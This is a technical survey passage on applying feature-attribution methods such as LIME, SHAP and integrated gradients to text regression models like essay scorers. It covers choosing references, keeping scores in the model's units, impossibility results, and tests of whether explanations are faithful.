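Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME behaves sensibly on some simple models. If a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. Their result for linear models that use normalized word frequencies matters more for regression. In these models, deleting some words increases the values of the rest, and LIME's coefficients are about 1.36 times the words' actual contributions. LIME ranks the words correctly, but a word that contributes 0.50 points appears to contribute 0.68.

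Users can check the coefficients against the linear model's prediction for the original text and a measure of fit (R²), which the software also computes. A user who sees that the linear model predicts 2.625 stars and the real model predicts 2.0 at least knows that the coefficients leave something out.

### Sampling and KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the words. Twenty words have over a million subsets, and Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at around 15 or 20 inputs. One approximation averages over a few random orders of inserting the words, which takes about N model runs per order for a text of N words. According to Miglani and colleagues, this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

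The other common approximation is KernelSHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee keep LIME's regression but choose the weights so that it yields Shapley values. A text with k of its N words present gets the weight

π = (N − 1) / (C(N, k) × k × (N − k))

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of N. For k = 0 and k = N the weight is infinite, so the fitted model has to match the real one exactly on the empty text and the full text. In the review model, this fixes the intercept at 3 and forces the coefficients to sum to −1.0. The other two texts have equal weights, and the best fit is again +0.25 and −1.25. This time it predicts 2.0 stars for "not good", at the price of larger errors on the two one-word reviews.

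KernelSHAP weights altered texts quite differently from LIME. For a ten-word text, it gives a version with only one word left the same weight as a version with one word missing, and 70 times the weight of a version with five words left. LIME gives nearly empty texts almost no weight.

### LIME's software expects probabilities

The LIME package's documentation lists a regression mode for tables but none for text. Its text explainer requires a function that takes a list of texts and returns the probability of each class for each text. ELI5's *black box text classifiers* tutorial also uses a function that returns probabilities.

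A text regressor that returns plain numbers needs a small wrapper to work with LIME. It should be enough to put the scores in a single column and set LIME to explain column 0 instead of the default, column 1. LIME's calculation doesn't need probabilities. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that even for classifiers, LIME fits a real-valued output, which happens to be a class probability.

Passing the grades through a sigmoid to make them look like probabilities would be a mistake, because a sigmoid compresses high and low grades more than middling ones, so the coefficients would no longer be in points. Dividing the grades by 6 is harmless, because the coefficients shrink by the same factor and multiplying by 6 restores them.

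### Deleting, masking and replacing

A real model has no variable g to set to 0, so the software has to produce a text without the word. Deleting the word shortens the text and puts the words on either side next to each other. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so a "good" in the first sentence and a "good" in the last share one coefficient. The documentation recommends turning this off for models that use word order, as transformers do. LIME then scores each position separately and replaces each removed word with the filler "UNKWORDZ". The user can choose another filler, such as the model's mask token.

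Masking a word keeps the length of the text and the position of every other word. Another explanation package, ferret, masks tokens by default in its version of LIME. But an encoder trained to guess hidden words may partly recover the missing word from its context, and then the word's score measures only what the word adds to that guess. An essay scorer may also have seen no masks since its original training as a language model.

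The third option is to replace the word with another that fits. Miglani and colleagues recommend this, using the example of a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. Changing only the token "Palm" produces a city that doesn't exist, but replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" keeps the sentence natural. The score then measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle.

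The choice between deleting a word and replacing it can reverse the sign of the word's score. Suppose a model gives an essay with the misspelling "recieve" a grade of 3.6. Deleting the word leaves a sentence without a verb and lowers the grade to 3.5, so the word gets a score of +0.1. Correcting the spelling instead raises the grade to 3.8, which gives the misspelled word a score of −0.2. A student who wants to know how much the misspelling lowered the grade needs the second score. Quality estimation has a similar problem, because deleting a word from a translation creates an omission, which is itself an error. A mistranslated word could therefore get a positive score merely because omitting it lowers the predicted quality further.

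Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three definitions of f(S), the score when only the words in S are present:

- Fixed reference: put one chosen filler in every gap.
- Marginal: average the score over replacements drawn without regard to the words in S.
- Conditional: average the score over the texts that are likely given the words in S.

The marginal and conditional versions give the same result only if the words are independent of one another, and words in language never are. Marginal replacement ignores the surrounding words, so it can turn "Palm Coast, FL" into "Seattle, FL".

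The conditional version keeps the texts realistic but requires some way of generating likely words. It can also give a score to a word that the model ignores. Suppose a model responds only to "good", and "very" often comes before "good" in reviews. Keeping "very" makes "good" more likely to appear in the gap, which raises the average rating, so "very" gets a positive score. That score reflects English usage as much as the model. The method can also make a word with close synonyms seem unimportant. If the likely replacements for "awful" are "terrible" and "dreadful", the rating barely changes.

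Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, but to make it computable they assume that the inputs are independent, which gives marginal expectations instead. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" on a chart of word scores how the software handled the missing words.

Deletion and masking can produce texts unlike anything in the training data. LIME, for example, removes about half of an essay's distinct words on average. Miglani and colleagues caution that a model's outputs may not be accurate on such texts. Part of a word's score may then reflect the effect of broken sentences on the model. The same problem complicates tests that evaluate explanations by removing words.

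### Different runs, different words

LIME and the Shapley approximations rely on random samples, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this for a BERT sentiment classifier on 500 restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp. They explained every review five times with different random seeds, then compared the rankings of the tokens:

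| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Random orders, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 samples, two runs shared about one of their five most important tokens. The 25 random orders took the longest despite their small number, because each order requires running the model once per token.

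Yang and colleagues think text is difficult because single words and short phrases can have large effects, and a sample that misses them is misleading. Rankings became less stable as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Small samples also leave the regression with more unknowns than data points when a review has more tokens than there are samples.

These were classifiers, but KernelSHAP handles a grade exactly as it handles a class probability, so essay scorers probably have the same problem. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients stabilize as the number of samples grows, but the number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so the result offers little reassurance for texts as long as essays.

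Some changes in the ranking don't matter to someone reading scores in points, such as two words scored +0.01 and +0.02 swapping places. A practical test is to run the method several times and check whether each score varies by less than the differences the reader cares about.

Yang and colleagues' solution was to train a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values directly. It took under 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, and always gave the same values for the same text. Those values can still be wrong, however, and developers have to train a new explainer for each model.

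### Phrases and sentences

These methods can also work on groups of words. Captum, the software that Miglani and colleagues describe, lets users group words and remove each group as a unit. They suggest grouping a city with its state, or a name with its pronoun. If "not good" is one unit in the review model, it gets −1.0, and the effect of the interaction between "not" and "good" no longer has to be divided between them.

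Grouping also reduces computation. An essay with ten paragraphs has only 1,024 subsets of paragraphs, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Interpreto, another explanation package, offers LIME for tokens, words or sentences. By default, it works on words and generates 100 perturbations, fewer than the number of words in a typical essay, so sentences would be the safer choice for essays.

The scores depend on how the words are grouped. In a model that gives 1 point only when three particular words all occur, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of the words are treated as a group, the group gets 1/2 rather than 2/3, the sum of their separate values. A sentence scored as a whole may get a score near zero because nothing in it affects the prediction, or because an elegant phrase and a bad mistake cancel out.

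### Scorers behind an interface

Each run of a commercial model behind an API is a paid request. Explaining one 500-word essay takes 501 requests with occlusion, 5,000 with LIME's defaults and about 12,500 with 25 random orders. The money or time each run takes matters more than the choice of method. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest, a fairly simple type of model, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

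If the service returns only whole-number grades, the user has to average many requests for each text. If grades for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 of them reduces the uncertainty to 0.1, and the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of 0.14. Occluding each of 500 words would then take 12,525 requests and still couldn't reliably detect a word that changes the grade by 0.1 points. Occluding 25 sentences instead would take 650 requests, and the effects to be detected are usually larger.

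## What mathematics guarantees and what the user must choose

Attribution scores can be complete whatever the reference input is, so completeness can't help anyone choose one. In the two-word review model, "not good" gets 2 stars, and any of the three other reviews could be the reference:

| Reference text | Its rating | Score for "good" | Score for "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 3 | +0.25 | −1.25 | −1.0 |
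| "good" | 4.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| "not" | 3 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on every row. When "good" is the reference, both texts contain "good", so it can't account for any of the difference and "not" gets the whole −2.5. This explanation is right for someone who asks why the review didn't get the 4.5 stars that "good" gets alone. Someone who asks how the review differs from one with neither word needs the explanation in the first row, which is also complete but gives "good" +0.25.

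### Why a grade needs a comparison

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that a single reference is enough for a classifier because it has a decision boundary, as long as the reference contains no information about any class. Regression has no such boundary, so the user has to choose the reference, even when the model is linear.

Their main example is a network that takes a map of one year's surface temperatures and predicts the global average, with natural fluctuations removed. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this one prediction against four reference maps:

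| Reference map | Its prediction | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores were |
|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | mainly the midlatitudes, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, two oceans |

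An explanation that uses an all-zero reference mostly shows that the tropics are warm. The Himalayas matter little in that explanation, but they matter a lot when the reference is the nineteenth century.

The closest equivalent for an essay scorer would be to use a real essay that got a 3 as the reference instead of a blank page. Two maps show the same places in the same positions, but the 57th word of one essay has nothing to do with the 57th word of another. A real text is therefore probably a good reference only if it is an edited version of the text being explained, such as "good" for "not good".

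Some methods fix the reference without the user choosing it. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, implicitly use zero. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations for chaotic convection. In the system's raw coordinates, zero is a state the system never visits. After the usual standardization of the inputs, zero is the average state. Routine preprocessing can therefore change the comparison on which the explanation is based.

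Higgs and colleagues also found that signed scores from plain gradients had almost no correlation with those from these implicit-reference methods (between −0.08 and 0.02). They attribute this to the methods measuring different things. Disagreement between two heatmaps is therefore evidence that one is wrong only if both use the same reference and measure the same quantity. Mamalakis and colleagues got nearly identical maps from integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values when the references matched, though they suspect that their network was close to linear. Sarpong and Commey want every study of attributions to report its assumptions, including the reference.

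### The auction

Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should specify the reference value as part of the question. They use an auction to illustrate this. One bidder is ready to pay 1,100 and another 900, and the item sells for the higher bid:

y = max(1100, 900) = 1100

Relative to a price of zero, both bidders deserve credit, because either alone would have bought the item. The Shapley values are 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower.

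Now suppose the seller has a reserve price of 1,000 and won't sell for less. She wants to know why she got 1,100 rather than 1,000. The lower bidder wouldn't have bought the item, so the higher bidder gets credit for the whole 100.

One could also turn the problem into a classification, "sold" or "not sold", and explain that. Letzgus and colleagues object that many different functions have the same boundary. For example, a price P and the quantity P²/1000 exceed 1,000 in the same cases, but when P is 1,100, the second quantity is 1,210. Explaining the second would therefore mean distributing an excess of 210 over the boundary instead of 100. Turning an essay scorer into a pass/fail classifier would lose the size of the grade difference in the same way.

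### Many texts with the same score

A user can usually name a reference value, as in "why 2 stars rather than 3?", but most methods require a reference input, and different inputs can have the same value. In the review model, the empty review and "not" both get 3 stars. The difference to explain is −1.0 either way, yet "good" gets +0.25 when the reference is the empty review and −1.0 when it is "not". For a real essay scorer, an enormous number of texts would score close to 3.

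Letzgus and colleagues discuss several partial solutions to this problem. The simplest is to average the explanations over several references. With equal weights, the two 3-star references give −0.375 for "good" and −0.625 for "not". Averaging reduces the influence of any one reference, but it takes more computation, and someone still has to choose the references and their weights.

Clipping keeps the original reference input and changes the function instead, to

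g(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

where ỹ is the reference value. Everything below ỹ now counts as zero. In the auction, the higher bidder alone gives 100, the lower bidder alone gives 0, and both together give 100, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0, as they should be. Clipping in this form works only if ỹ lies between zero and the prediction.

Clipping can also create interactions that the model doesn't have. Suppose an essay scorer adds 3 points for a clear argument and 1 point for a good conclusion, and a student with both asks why she got 4 rather than 3. Clipping at 3 raises every lower score to 3, so neither feature changes the score alone, but together they add 1 point. Shapley values split that point into 0.5 and 0.5. Integrated gradients splits it into 0.75 and 0.25, because the clipped function rises only over the last quarter of the line, where the slopes are still 3 and 1. The two methods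 agree on the original model because it is a plain sum.

The two remaining remedies are mainly for LRP, which works backwards through the network's layers and so needs more than a new output formula. One, retraining, fits a second network to f(x) − ỹ for predictions near the reference value. The new network may rely on different features, so its explanations may not apply to the original model. It may also learn only to subtract a constant in the last layer, which leaves the explanation unchanged, so Letzgus and colleagues recommend freezing that layer's constants.

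Restructuring rewrites the last two layers without any training. For bids of 1,100 and 900, a network can compute the higher bid as half their sum plus half their difference, or 1,000 + 100. Restructuring subtracts the reference value mostly from the large, coarse part. With a reserve price of 1,000 as the reference, it leaves 50 from the sum and 50 from the difference, which raises the difference's share of what the explanation distributes from 9% to 50%. The network must end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear one, and a text regressor with a linear output directly on the encoder's pooled vector doesn't.

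Letzgus and colleagues tested both remedies on five small tabular problems with 4 to 13 inputs, using the Shapley values of the clipped model as the standard. Restructuring gave a squared error about 22% lower than scaling down the old LRP scores did, and retraining gave one 17% lower. Because the standard relies on clipping, this test can't detect errors that clipping introduces.

### Explaining one part of the scale

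A later method divides the whole output scale into ranges. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, attach a set of "range experts" to the model, each of which covers one stretch of the scale. With ranges one point wide, a grade of 4.2 becomes

4.2 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2

The user then asks about a weighted sum of these parts. For example, "What lifts this essay above 3?" is a question about the fourth and fifth parts, which total 1.2 points. If the explanation of each part is complete, so is the explanation of any weighted sum of the parts.

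In one example, a network predicted ratings of Spanish red wines from features such as price, year and region. Ordinary integrated gradients ranked price as by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. In the more detailed explanation from the range experts, price mainly separated decent wines from poor ones and did little to separate excellent wines from good ones.

Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. For faces it estimated to be over 77, the explanation of the top range suggested that the mouth area lowered the estimate, which the ordinary explanation had not shown. The researchers checked this by pasting in the eyes or mouth of an average, younger face. Younger eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but a younger mouth raised it in many cases. This is better evidence than the heatmap alone because it tests a prediction about the model.

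On five image and tabular datasets, the method improved results on a test that replaces the highest-ranked inputs. The improvement was 2% to 11% for integrated gradients and 3% to 51% for LRP. LRP again requires training a substitute for the top of the network. Perturbation methods need only the clipped outputs, so range experts should also work for a text scorer behind an API, though a reference text is still necessary. Plain gradients don't work here because, at a grade of 4.2, the first four parts have reached their maximum and their gradients are zero.

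### Keeping the unit

Letzgus and colleagues prefer complete methods for regression because the scores are in the same unit as the prediction. They point out that multiplying any scores by a constant can give them the right sum, but is unlikely to turn them into real contributions. Dividing the occlusion scores for "not good" by 3.5 makes them sum to −1.0, but gives "good" a score of −0.29, which is neither the effect of deleting the word nor its Shapley value.

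Developers often train on a standardized target, t = (y − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean grade and σ the standard deviation. To convert attribution scores back into points, multiply them by σ:

f(x) − f(x′) = σ × (t(x) − t(x′))

The mean cancels, so adding it to the word scores would be an error. Suppose μ is 3.5 and σ is 0.8. An essay with t = 1.25 has a grade of 4.5, and a reference with t = −0.5 has a grade of 3.1. The word scores sum to 1.75 before conversion and to 1.4 points after it, and a word score of +0.25 becomes +0.2 points. Standardization also moves the zero, so a method with an implicit reference value of zero compares the essay with the average grade of 3.5.

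If the model predicts the logarithm of a price, no single factor converts its scores to euros. A score of +0.1 multiplies the price by about 1.105, and the resulting change in euros depends on the other features. Converting the model's output to euros before explaining it solves this problem. Letzgus and colleagues likewise recommend rescaling the model itself, then checking that the scores sum to f(x) − ỹ.

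Islam, Weber and colleagues warn in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* that normalization and standardization easily break completeness on the original scale. They worked with tables of flight delays and criticize LIME for standardizing the input values, which loses their original proportions. LIME for text avoids this problem because it only records whether a word is present, but a standardized grade still needs to be converted back to the original scale.

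### An impossibility theorem

An attribution score may not predict what happens when the input changes, even if it uses a sensible reference and the right unit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of models and methods, such scores are not guaranteed to predict this better than guessing.

In their setup, a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to a distance δ while everything else stays the same. Say that the output either rises or falls as the feature increases. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which. The theorem has three conditions:

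- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

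Then every rule for deciding from the attribution scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing a falling output, and specificity is the same for a rising one. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, while a rule that always predicts "falling" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases the two values sum to 1, and according to the theorem, no rule based on the scores can achieve a higher sum for all models in the class.

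Two invented essay scorers that use only length show why. Scorer A gives 2 points plus 0.004 points per word. Scorer B's grade rises from 2 points for an empty page to 5 points at 400 words, then falls by 0.01 points for each further word. Both give a 500-word essay a 4 and an empty page a 2. With the empty page as the baseline, completeness requires length to get an attribution of +2 in both cases. But 50 more words would raise the grade to 4.2 with scorer A and lower it to 3.5 with scorer B. The attribution depends only on the difference between the grades for the essay and the empty page, which doesn't determine how the grade changes near 500 words.

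A score of zero can mislead in the same way. In scorer B, an essay of about 267 words also gets a grade of 4, so length has a score of zero when that essay is the reference, even though every extra word changes the grade. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results.

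The plain gradient does distinguish the two scorers, since it is 0.004 for A and −0.01 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds whenever the change to the input is small enough. This guarantee helps less with text, because swapping one word for another is not a small change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still usually work for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. Only one of the eight datasets, on the ages of abalone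 (a shellfish), had a numerical target, and none contained text.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a word that is either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, which might include a position in a text that can hold any word in the vocabulary. The two-word review model still has the same problem, since "good" has a Shapley value of +0.25 in "not good" although deleting it raises the rating.

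### Testing the question directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on inputs that settle it. They work out how many runs this takes for the question of whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any response of at least ε within a distance δ. After n random tests, the chance of detecting it is at least

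1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 tests give a 90% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, in an example where a 5% change in the input should move the output by more than 1%, they need roughly 20,000 runs.

For text, the number of model runs needed depends on how specific the question is. Testing whether correcting "recieve" would raise an essay's grade takes two runs. This is the same calculation as explaining the essay against its corrected version, just as −2.5 was exactly the effect of adding "not" to "good". Testing whether any one-word replacement could raise the grade of a 500-word essay by half a point would take 15 million runs with a vocabulary of 30,000 words. Attribution scores may still help suggest which replacements to try.

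Later papers add negative results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models with misleading SHAP scores. The output of one of these models can't change faster than a fixed rate, so the problem isn't limited to models with sudden jumps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features carry nearly the same information, training can produce two equally accurate models that rank them in opposite orders. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve this when the features have equal effects. This problem depends on which model training happens to produce, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about explaining a model one already has.

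*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem relies on complex functions, and proves that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The contrast seems overstated, since Bilodeau and colleagues also use simple counterexamples. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. However, it applies this idea to networks designed to produce their own attributions, so it isn't a ready-made way to explain an existing essay scorer.

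## Computational tests of whether explanations reflect the model

The impossibility theorem does not establish how faithful attribution scores are for the models people use. Only experiments can show that, and many developers never run any. Islam and colleagues cite a review that found that 81% of papers describing a machine-learning application as explainable did not measure the quality of its explanations.

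Explanations are hard to test mainly because researchers have no known correct explanation to compare them with. The formula of the two-word review model shows exactly what that model computes, but nobody can read a real encoder this way. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest, scrambling the model's weights, planting a cue whose importance they know, or comparing several methods.

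### Deleting or keeping the top-ranked words

If an explanation has found the words that matter, deleting them should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only them should change it little. The usual measures for a text x and its k highest-ranked words are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the k words)

For a classifier, f is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation then has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If deleting the top three words lowers the probability to 30%, and keeping only those three gives 85%, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

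Both numbers depend on k. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) avoided choosing a single k by masking from 0% to 100% of the words, in steps of 10% and in order of importance, then computing the area under the model's performance curve. They did the same with random rankings, because masking words at random also hurts performance. Across three text classification tasks and three types of network, gradient-based explanations did best overall on criteria that included this test and agreement with human annotators.

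Deletion tests are hard to interpret because a prediction may change for either of two reasons. The deleted words may have mattered, or the remaining text may be so odd that the model responds to it unpredictably. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that evaluations typically delete words or replace them with a fixed value. They argue for keeping the altered texts within the model's training distribution. Comparing a method with a random ranking only partly solves the problem. Deleting verbs probably damages a sentence more than deleting adjectives, so a method that happened to rank verbs highly would score well without reflecting the model more faithfully.

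A "soft" version of the test masks part of every word's embedding, in proportion to the word's attribution score, instead of deleting whole words. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used it alongside the ordinary version because deleting words can produce unnatural inputs. But a partly masked embedding isn't a word either, so the soft version has the same problem as the intermediate points on the path used by integrated gradients.

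### Deletion when the output is a grade

With a classifier, one expects the probability of the predicted class to fall as the important words disappear. A grade has no such expected direction. In the review model, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give "not" −1.25 and "good" +0.25, so "not" is the more important word. These are the ratings as one deletes the words of "not good" in either order:

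| Order of deletion | Full text | One word deleted | Both deleted | Absolute changes from the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5, then 1.0 |
| "good", then "not" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0, then 1.0 |

Deleting "not" first raises the rating by 2.5 stars, and deleting "good" next lowers it by 1.5. The explanation put the right word first, but someone who expected the rating to fall steadily would conclude that it had failed. Ranking the words by signed score doesn't help, because "good" then comes first as the only word with a positive score, and deleting it also raises the rating.

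Using absolute changes gives the right result here. The average absolute change is 1.75 stars when "not" is removed first and 1.0 when "good" is. The curve still isn't steady, because after "not" is removed, removing "good" shrinks the change from 2.5 to 1.0 stars.

In *BEExAI*, a software library and benchmark for models that use tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) adopted this solution for regression, ranking features by the absolute size of their scores and measuring the absolute change in the prediction. They knew of no earlier research on the question. On a dataset of diamonds, the sufficiency curve with absolute scores changed most when they removed the top features and flattened out later, as they expected. With signed scores, the curve moved when they removed the features with the largest positive scores, hardly moved in the middle, and moved again when they removed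 those with the most negative scores.

Using absolute values, however, means the test ignores the direction of each effect. An explanation with every sign reversed gets exactly the same result, so a student could be told that her misspellings raised her grade and the test would not detect the error. Opposite effects can also cancel. If the two most important phrases in an essay contribute +1.0 and −0.9 points, deleting both changes the grade by only 0.1, which makes a correct explanation look poor. For a text regressor, it would probably be better to delete words with positive and negative scores in separate runs and record the direction of each change. Even then, interactions between words, as in "not good", would make some correct explanations fail the test.

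*BEExAI* has six measures of faithfulness, and they don't agree on a winner. Here are five of them for a neural network trained on the diamond data, with the target rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Shapley sampling | Integrated gradients | LIME | DeepLift | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.784 | 0.302 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.077 |
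| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.700 | 0.975 | 0.875 |

The plain gradient ranks last on the first three measures and first on infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the effect of perturbing the input. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input. It ranks first on monotonicity, which measures whether the prediction moves steadily as features are added back in order of importance.

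For neural networks, Shapley sampling came first on at least 59% of the datasets by four of the six measures. Part of that lead may arise because Shapley sampling computes its scores by removing features, and these measures also test scores by removing features. If both replace the removed features with the same value, Shapley sampling has an advantage that doesn't depend on how well it describes the model's response to ordinary inputs.

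### Randomizing the model

A different approach is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output layer, until the network retained nothing from its training. After each step they explained the same picture again and computed the rank correlation between the old and new pixel scores. A correlation of 1 means that both sets of scores rank the pixels in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

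Plain gradients passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed nearly the same even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

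For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the correlation remained high, and a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomized several blocks of layers. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the input image remains visible in the map whatever the network's weights are.

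The signs of the scores matter even more when the model predicts a grade. Reversing every weight in w in the linear output ŷ = w·h + b produces a model that ranks the best essays last. Every integrated-gradients score keeps its size but changes sign, so the correlation between the original and reversed models' scores is −1, or 1 if only absolute values are compared. A benchmark that uses only absolute scores, as *BEExAI* does for regression, can't distinguish the two models' explanations.

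Adebayo and colleagues also randomized the training data. They shuffled the labels and trained each network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new pictures, the network did no better than guessing. Plain gradients again changed substantially. Integrated-gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. To run this test on an essay scorer, one would shuffle the grades among the essays and retrain the model.

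Passing these checks is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model, since a program that assigned random numbers to words would also pass because its output would change every time. Failing them may be due to the test images as much as to the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. With these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed on these tasks, so the checks gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

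A saliency map can also change for a trivial reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that on images, all the methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to random weights. It suggests that randomizing the weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients.

For text, Atanasova and colleagues designed a graded version of the check. They take pairs of networks with the same architecture, some trained from different random starting points and some never trained, and measure how similar the two networks' activations are for the same text. Then they test whether pairs with more similar activations also have more similar explanations. The test doesn't use class probabilities, so it should work for text regressors too.

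### Planting a cue that the model uses

If researchers train a model to rely on a pattern they chose, they know part of what a correct explanation should show. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this with text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They were motivated by earlier studies showing that BERT models trained to classify film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A model that predicts stars could easily learn the same shortcut.

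They added invented tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random places in copies of real texts, and let the tokens determine the label. There were three kinds of cue:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

The modified datasets were 20% larger than the originals, so the models still had to learn the ordinary task. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models relied on the cue by using test texts where only the cue predicted the label. BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, and an LSTM, an older type of network, at least 99.8%. Models trained without the cue got 50%, the same as guessing, so the models trained with it must have based their predictions for these texts on the cue tokens.

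A faithful explanation should rank the cue's tokens at the top. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. The mean rank is how far down the list one must go to find all of the cue's tokens. If an explanation puts the tokens of a two-token cue in places 1 and 7, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Bastings and colleagues compared six versions of the gradient, two of gradient times input, eight of integrated gradients and several of LIME. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. Details such as the reference input, or the choice between norm and dot product, could affect the results considerably, so a finding that integrated gradients works is hard to use without the exact settings.

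Testing with a planted cue avoids the main weakness of deletion, because the evidence that the model uses the cue is its accuracy, not its response to broken sentences. But a planted cue is far simpler than most of what a model learns from real text, so a method that finds it might still miss a weak argument spread over three paragraphs. The test also checks only the ranking of a few tokens, so the scores of all the other words could be wrong.

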